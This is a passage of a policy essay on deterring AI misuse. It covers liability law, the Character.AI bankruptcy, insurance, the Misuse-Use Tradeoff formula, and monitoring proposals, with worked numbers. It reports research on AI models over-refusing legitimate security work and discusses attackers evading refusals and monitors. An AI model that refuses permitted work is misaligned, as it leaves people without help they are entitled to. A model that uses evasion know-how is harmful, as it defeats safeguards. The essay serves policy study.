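- A company's liability does not shrink because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. This weakens the defence that the user committed the crime.
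- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once the victim has shown that a claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

A victim of AI misuse would still have to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A model that refused most dangerous requests might meet that expectation even if a determined criminal eventually got round its safeguards.

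The directive also leaves out many victims. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property and data. A teenager who became seriously ill because of a deepfake might qualify, but a bank that lost money to a hacker would not. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, so someone who publishes a model as a hobby would not be liable, though a company that builds the same model into a product it sells would be.

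### A company that cannot pay

Character.AI was valued at more than a billion dollars in 2023 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). On 12 October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). In its court papers, the company listed potential litigation liabilities among the causes, along with high costs and its dealings with regulators.

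The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court statement. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, but its total income never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost money even if nobody had sued. By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month.

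The bankruptcy is a better example of Shavell's concern about injurers who can't pay. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, to the extent the law allows. A buyer would get the app without the lawsuits over how it was run, and the people suing would have to claim a share of whatever the sale raised. Secured lenders and the bankruptcy lawyers usually get paid first.

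At an auction in December, one bidder offered more than $32 million for the platform and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid was in cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. Even if it approves them, the total of about $52 million would only slightly exceed the lowest figure for the company's debts, which doesn't include any new damages.

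The families who settled in January had also sued Google, which could easily afford to pay. Future victims of a small developer may have no wealthy partner company to sue. The threat of damages also deters a company less as it approaches bankruptcy, because its owners have little left to lose. A struggling company may even cut safety staff to save money, knowing that it will probably close before anyone wins a lawsuit.

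### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a way around this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No court could collect the cost of a catastrophe afterwards, so Weil would charge the developer for the risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Punitive damages are payments on top of the victim's actual loss. Each award would include

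expected harm that courts could never collect ÷ expected number of smaller cases.

Suppose a model is likely to cause 100 smaller harms of $1 million each, and has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. Dividing that among the 100 cases adds $1 million to each award. The developer would then pay $200 million instead of $100 million, and could save money by making the model safer.

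The calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 100, the extra payment would be $10 million per case, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two figures. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that awards of ten or more times the victim's loss will rarely be constitutional. Weil wants courts or legislatures to allow punitive damages without malice or recklessness, but the constitutional limit would be harder to change.

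Weil's method also depends on smaller cases occurring first. Hacking produces many of them, and a company whose model helps with many minor break-ins might reasonably pay for the risk of a major one. But a biological attack could happen without any smaller cases before it.

Compulsory insurance, the other part of Weil's proposal, would help in cases like Character.AI's. Developers of potentially dangerous models would have to buy cover before training or releasing them, so victims could collect even if the company failed. The insurer would want to inspect the safeguards before setting a price, and the developer would pay for a risky design immediately through higher premiums, instead of after a trial years later. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been very few. They might charge far too much or refuse to cover the worst risks.

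An insurance requirement would work much like a licence, because a developer that no insurer would accept could not release its model. Open-weight developers would probably pay the most, since they have little control over their models after release. Higher premiums might be a fair price for the added risk, but they could also leave the market to a few rich companies.

### Restriction as a response to lawsuits

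In October 2025, long before any jury could have ordered it to pay damages, Character.AI announced that it would stop teenagers from talking to its chatbots. It was facing lawsuits and pressure from regulators at the time (Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT about a month after the Raines sued. The timing suggests that the threat of liability can change a product quickly, although publicity and the prospect of new laws also put pressure on the companies.

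How much the Character.AI ban protected minors is disputed. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged in a complaint that in practice it applied only to users who reported being under 18. A company worried about lawsuits may choose a measure that looks good in court over one that works. But stricter age checks burden adults, who have to prove their age to keep using the service. 404 Media reported that users complained about invasive age verification and new filters, and that one called the latest model "lobotomized". It attributed the decline to the poor economics of AI apps as well as regulation, so liability explains only part of it.

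Developers may restrict too much because they would pay for the harm from an answer but receive only a small part of its benefit. Suppose people ask a million questions about computer security. Each answer is worth $2 to the person asking, or $2 million in total, but the company earns only two cents on each, or $20,000. If one answer leads to $100,000 in damages, society gains $1.9 million from answering them all, while the company loses $80,000. The company would rather refuse to answer, unless it can charge more or identify the dangerous user.

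*Mapping AI Policy* warns that unclear liability rules could make models overly cautious and less useful for teaching and research. Clearer rules would help. If a company were liable only when it failed to take reasonable care, it could answer the million questions once it had adequate safeguards. But victims would get nothing when a careful company's model still helped someone hurt them, and courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable care for a technology that changes every few months. Strict liability avoids that question and compensates more victims, but it gives the company a stronger reason to refuse to answer.

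## What the cases share and where they differ

The threat of damages can make a developer restrict its product, but whether the restriction prevents misuse depends on who the offenders are and what else they can use. The table compares the cases on five points. The answers are rough, and most have exceptions.

| Case | Would punishment deter offenders? | Close substitute? | Traceable to a person? | Harm reversible? | Legitimate users affected |
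|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household gas | No | Not for many people | Not relevant | No | Almost none |
| OxyContin | Probably few | Yes, heroin and other pills | Not tested | Not after a death | Few |
| Methamphetamine ingredients | Unclear | Yes, other ingredients | Sometimes | Partly | People with colds |
| Danish DNA database | Yes, especially first offenders | No, DNA is hard to avoid leaving | Yes | Depends on the crime | Innocent people facing charges |
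| Maryland gun records | Not through the records | Yes, guns from elsewhere | Only to a gun | No | All buyers of new handguns |
| Printer dots | Unclear | Probably, other equipment | Only to a printer | Partly | All users, who lose some privacy |
| Booters | Many customers | Yes, other sites | Sometimes | Mostly | Almost none |
| Biological weapons | Hardly any | Partly, other models and textbooks | Sometimes, but slowly | No | Biologists |
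| Hacking | Some criminals, hardly any state hackers | Yes, stolen accounts and other models | Sometimes | Partly | Security professionals |
| Sexual deepfakes | Probably many teenagers | Yes, other sites and apps | Often, within a school | Rarely | Few on nudify sites, many on image editors |
| Planned violence | Rarely | Yes, search engines and other chatbots | Yes, on a hosted model | No | Everyone monitored, some wrongly reported |

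Restriction had its clearest success with household gas, and accountability with the Danish DNA database. Neither measure was easy to evade. Critics usually raise substitutes as an objection to restriction, but substitutes also weaken accountability, because an offender who fears a provider's logs can choose a tool that keeps none.

Biological weapons and planned violence are similar in how well deterrence works and whether the harm can be reversed. Punishment after the act comes too late in both cases, but they call for different preventive measures. Biological weapons require specialised knowledge, so a filter can concentrate on a few subjects. A chatbot could withhold very little that a shooter needs, so preventing a shooting depends more on somebody noticing the plan.

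The answers for hacking are mixed in almost every column, which may be why AI companies have tried nearly every measure against it. Open-weight models change the answers in two columns, because they give offenders a close substitute and remove most of the records that would link an act to a person.

### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

A safeguard that stops most misuse can still do more harm than good if it also blocks a lot of legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell turn their Misuse-Use Tradeoff into a formula:

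Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses).

A result above 1 means the harm the safeguard prevents is greater than the value it destroys. The paper also defines targetedness in words, but that definition inverts the fraction, so the formula is safer to follow.

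Suppose there is one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 5,000 times as much harm as an average legitimate use does good. The Value Ratio is 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5, so the model does twice as much good as harm even without safeguards. Now suppose a filter blocks 90 per cent of misuses and 1 per cent of legitimate uses. If a block stops the activity completely, the Targetedness Ratio is 90 ÷ 1 = 90, and the filter prevents 0.5 × 90 = 45 times as much harm as the value it destroys.

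If 60 per cent of the blocked offenders find a substitute that works equally well, the average effect on the misuses caught falls from 1 to 0.4. The result is 0.5 × 90 × 0.4 = 18, which is still very good.

The outcome would be much worse if the substitute were more dangerous, as heroin was for OxyContin users. If each act committed with the substitute does *h* times the original harm, the average effect is 1 − 0.6 × *h*, which reaches zero when *h* is about 1.67. Above that, the filter increases total harm, however few legitimate users it blocks.

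A filter with a high ratio also isn't necessarily the best one. A stricter filter than the one in the example might block 95 per cent of misuses but also 3 per cent of uses. The figures below compare the two filters for 10,000 uses and one misuse, in units of the value of an average use.

| | Original filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, no substitutes | 45 | 15.8 |
| Harm prevented, no substitutes | 4,500 | 4,750 |
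| Value lost | 100 | 300 |
| Net gain, no substitutes | 4,400 | 4,450 |
| Net gain if 60% of blocked offenders switch | 1,700 | 1,600 |

The stricter filter has a much lower ratio but a slightly higher net gain, as long as offenders can't switch to a competitor. A company whose competitors have weak safeguards may therefore do more good with a more lenient filter. This assumes that honest users who are blocked don't switch too. If they could switch as easily as offenders, they would lose less, and the stricter filter would again have the higher net gain.

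Honest users may well find it harder to switch models. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that attackers can choose models without safeguards, while network defenders usually have to use the tools their organisation allows.

They also found that filters can block far more than 1 per cent of legitimate use. They gave 2,390 requests from an American college competition, in which students defend live networks against professional attackers, to three models from 2024. The models refused or evaded 12.2 per cent of all the requests and 43.8 per cent of those about making a system harder to attack. Replacing 1 per cent with 43.8 per cent in the example lowers the result from 45 to about 1, or to 0.4 if 60 per cent of offenders switch. Newer models may do better, and a person can reword a refused request, but a filter that seems to work well on average can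 still fail one profession.

The models refused 21.8 per cent of the students' requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6 per cent of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claim from those requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. The higher rate is understandable, because attackers often make the same claim and a model can't check it, but this is a good argument for tiered access.

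Withdrawing a model from everyone is the least targeted restriction. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. A shutdown blocks 100 per cent of both misuses and uses, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1. A shutdown is worthwhile only if the model does more harm than good.

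### What an offender weighs

The tradeoff formula takes the offender's behaviour as given. To predict how offenders will respond to a safeguard, we need to know what they gain and what else they could do. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if it is worth more to them than any other use of their time and resources. In a simplified form of the model by Nagin and colleagues, someone misuses a tool if

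G − C − p × S > A.

As before, G is the gain, C is the effort and expense, and S is the loss from a sanction. A single probability of a sanction, p, replaces the earlier two. A is the value of the best alternative, which might be another tool or giving up.

| Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Raise C |
| Identity checks | Raise C and p |
| Logging and attribution | Raise p |
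| Bans | Add a small S, plus the cost of a new account |
| Prosecution and lawsuits against users | Raise S |
| Fast removal of harmful images | Lowers G |
| Warnings | Raise the p that people perceive, or remove an excuse |
| Release of a capable open-weight model | Raises A |

Developer liability is not in the table because it affects the offender only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to raise C or p.

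Suppose a hacker expects to gain $100 from an attack. Getting past a hosted model's safeguards takes effort worth $20, and there is a 5 per cent chance of a sanction that would cost the hacker $500. The attack is therefore worth $100 − $20 − $25 = $55. With a downloaded model, the effort rises to $50 but the chance of the same sanction falls to 1 per cent, so the attack is worth $45 and the hacker uses the hosted model. If the provider doubles the chance of a sanction to 10 per cent, the attack is worth only $30 on the hosted model. The hacker switches to the downloaded one and makes an expected $10 less than before. Misuse falls on the provider's service, but the attack still happens. The offenders who warned each other away from Grok Imagine seem to have reasoned like this.

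In the formula, doubling S has the same effect as doubling p. But real offenders seem to respond more to p, as Nagin found and Chalfin and McCrary report in *Criminal Deterrence* (2017). Becker showed that if people choose by expected utility, a stronger response to p implies that offenders like risk.

C is the easiest of these quantities for a company to test. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a hypothetical developer could do it:

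1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents a route to large-scale harm.
2. Testers try to get answers, and the developer records how long each one takes. A separate team finds out how much time a ban costs an offender.
3. The developer adds this time to its estimate of how long an attack would take with an unguarded model.
4. It compares the total with an estimate of how long people would be willing to spend.

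If 30 per cent of would-be attackers would spend ten weeks on an attack but only 12 per cent would spend sixteen, safeguards that add six weeks would cut attempts by 60 per cent. Companies can measure the extra six weeks fairly well, but how long attackers would persist is mostly a guess. The method also covers only novices with less than $30,000.

### Acting early or late

Anderljung and Hazell prefer later measures because someone who sees what a user did with an answer can judge it better than a filter. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, which includes the targeted scam emails that Anderljung and Hazell discuss. The malicious part is the web page or attachment that the email asks someone to open. That content isn't in the model's input, so the model would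 have to refuse to write any emails to avoid writing phishing emails.

They therefore want most defences at the point of attack. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Such defences can be very effective. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in blocking it.

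Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful whatever the user does with them. They originally included sexual images of adults made without consent, but corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether the person consented, so it would have to refuse all sexual images of adults. They still consider that restriction worthwhile, because refusing to make nude images is a much smaller loss than refusing to write emails.

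The Misuse-Use formula supports intervening later against phishing. It gives less support to the general rule that later is better, because the harm to each innocent person can also grow at later steps. A mistaken refusal may waste a minute, while a mistaken report can bring the police to someone's door. If the police visit does 1,000 times as much harm as the refusal, a reporting system that prevents the same amount of misuse must make one-thousandth as many mistakes to be equally well targeted. That is very difficult for planned violence, because so few users are planning it.

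Defences at the point of attack avoid this problem, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such defences impose a great cost on the rest of society. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that these defences are still better than restricting models. They expect restrictions to gain a few months at most, and to fail everywhere at once if a breakthrough makes powerful models cheap to train. They would rather spend money protecting schools, hospitals and power grids.

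They concede that restricting access might help in the short run, and that American governments have organised this kind of defence poorly. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds a similar weakness in AI companies' safety policies, which concentrate on prevention and neglect how institutions would coordinate their response if prevention failed. The two approaches are therefore less opposed than they seem, since the extra months from a restriction are useful mainly if defenders use them to fix their systems.

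In biology, there may be no adequate defence once an attack has begun. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written mainly by Ryan Greenblatt, proposes catching attackers while they are still asking a model questions. It dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, when people could easily get past a model's refusals, and it doesn't rely on refusals being perfect.

Greenblatt would remove biology from the main model and offer it through a separate service. Users would have to submit something like a passport and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Several monitoring programs would score each exchange, and experts would read the most suspicious ones. If they found evidence of a planned attack, the company would ban the user and inform the FBI.

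Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 questions and the monitoring catches each one with a probability of only 5 per cent. The chance of catching the attacker at least once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

The calculation assumes that each question is a fresh chance to catch the attacker, but someone who finds a way to fool all the monitors may be able to use it every time. The chance of catching the attacker also depends on the number of questions, and would be only 40 per cent if ten good answers were enough. Greenblatt acknowledges that a few very good answers might be dangerous, but thinks this less likely.

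The monitors would also flag honest biologists. If they wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of harmless questions, a scientist who asks 1,000 such questions has a 63 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. The company therefore needs experts who can recognise ordinary research to review the flags before it bans anyone.

For hacking, Greenblatt accepts less reliable monitoring. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so AI mainly makes their work cheaper, and a provider might keep the damage below $100 million even if it missed tens of thousands of harmful requests. He doubts a company could check the identity of everyone who uses its main model, and without that check a banned hacker can return. The stolen accounts in Anthropic's cases show that this problem is serious.

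Greenblatt's proposal suits biology better than either refusals or punishment alone. It applies the tools of accountability before the harm and only to people who have passed an identity check. As Greenblatt says, it does nothing about open-weight models.

### How the strategies depend on each other

Refusals can make monitoring much more effective. Suppose monitoring catches only 0.5 per cent of harmful questions. An attacker who needs 100 answers and is never refused has a 39 per cent chance of being caught. If refusals block nine attempts out of ten, the same attacker has to ask about 1,000 questions, and the chance of being caught rises to 99.3 per cent. Weak refusals and weak monitoring can therefore work well together, provided the company bans the attacker promptly and the attacker can't easily get another account.

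Monitoring also helps developers improve refusals. Anthropic, for example, used its analysis of banned accounts to improve its classifiers. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its classifiers every 24 hours, and when ways of getting past its safeguards become cheap enough for a novice to buy on the black market, it buys them itself. Developers can also use monitoring logs to find harmless requests that the filter should have allowed.

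Both benefits depend on controlled access. A provider can't log how a model is used on someone else's computer, and logs from a stolen account can lead investigators to the wrong person. So even supporters of accountability have a reason to want some restrictions, at least on who can open an account and how easily a banned user can return.

Refusals can also work against logging, because a user who gives up on a hosted model may move to one that keeps no records. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed, and found that others had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average. Of 1,643 applications that used such models, 25 per cent were explicitly malicious, and the rest may include many by honest developers who were tired of refusals. These figures measure supply and do not show that refusals led anyone to use these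 models.

Whether a provider should refuse a request or answer and log it depends partly on how many people would switch to another tool if refused. Suppose 100 people ask for help with a crime. If the provider refuses, 40 give up and 60 use an unlogged tool. If it answers and logs the requests, logging has to deter at least 40 people or lead to their arrest in time to prevent as many crimes, which would be difficult. If 95 people would switch, logging would have to stop only five, and the police would also have evidence against the rest. Answering and logging could then be the better choice for a minor fraud. For a biological attack, preventing even five attempts would probably matter more than having better evidence about the others.

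### Combining safety rules with liability

A similar choice between prevention and later sanctions arises when governments regulate developers. Shavell's four factors favour using regulation and liability together when courts miss some of the harm. Another reason to combine them is that a company may not know what a court will expect of it. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) studies this problem under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have.

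Extra care saves the company money by reducing the expected harm, which matters to the company only if it would lose in court, and by making it less likely to lose. The company takes too much care when the legal standard is fairly clear, because a little more care then greatly reduces its chance of losing. It takes too little when the standard is so unclear that extra care hardly changes that chance.

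The following figures are invented, with money in millions of dollars. The developer's expected cost is its spending on safeguards plus the expected harm multiplied by its chance of losing. Depending on how much the developer spends, that chance is 100, 50 or 0 per cent under the fairly clear standard and 52, 50 or 48 per cent under the unclear one.

| Spending on safeguards | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, fairly clear standard | Developer's cost, unclear standard |
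|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| 20 | 35 | 55 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 44.4 |

Society does best if the developer spends $20 million, but the developer spends $30 million under the fairly clear standard and $10 million under the unclear one.

Suppose a regulator requires at least $10 million of spending and the standard is unclear. The developer knows that courts will expect more than the minimum, so its chance of losing becomes 100, 96 or 92 per cent. Its expected costs become $60 million, $53.7 million and $57.7 million, and it chooses to spend $20 million. The minimum can be set at half the ideal level because the threat of liability leads the developer to spend the other $10 million. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that a safety rule should be less strict when liability also applies. If companies are already too cautious, a minimum won't help and may make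 them more so.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found a gap in the model's proof, which they could repair with a mild extra assumption. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objected that a regulator in the model could achieve the ideal result without liability, which leaves no reason to use both. He argued instead for combining them because some companies are richer than others. A safety rule controls those that couldn't pay damages, and liability gives the richer ones a reason to do more. This fits AI well, since developers range from small start-ups to companies as rich as Google.

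D'Antoni and Tabbach add in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* that liability alone works badly when no payment can fully compensate the victim, as after a death or serious injury. This limitation applies to planned violence and biological attacks.

The law on AI misuse is still very unclear because courts have decided so few cases. In an earlier version of their paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) cited genetic engineering as a technology too new for anyone to know what a court would require. By their reasoning, AI developers will probably take too little care, and a modest legal minimum should help. That minimum may become unnecessary as courts decide more cases.

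But in the model, the company bears the full cost of its precautions. In practice, when a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user bears most of the loss, so a developer may make its chatbot refuse too often even while spending too little on testing and monitoring. A legal minimum is therefore better suited to safety tests, record-keeping and incident reports than to how often a chatbot must refuse. The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 mostly take this approach.
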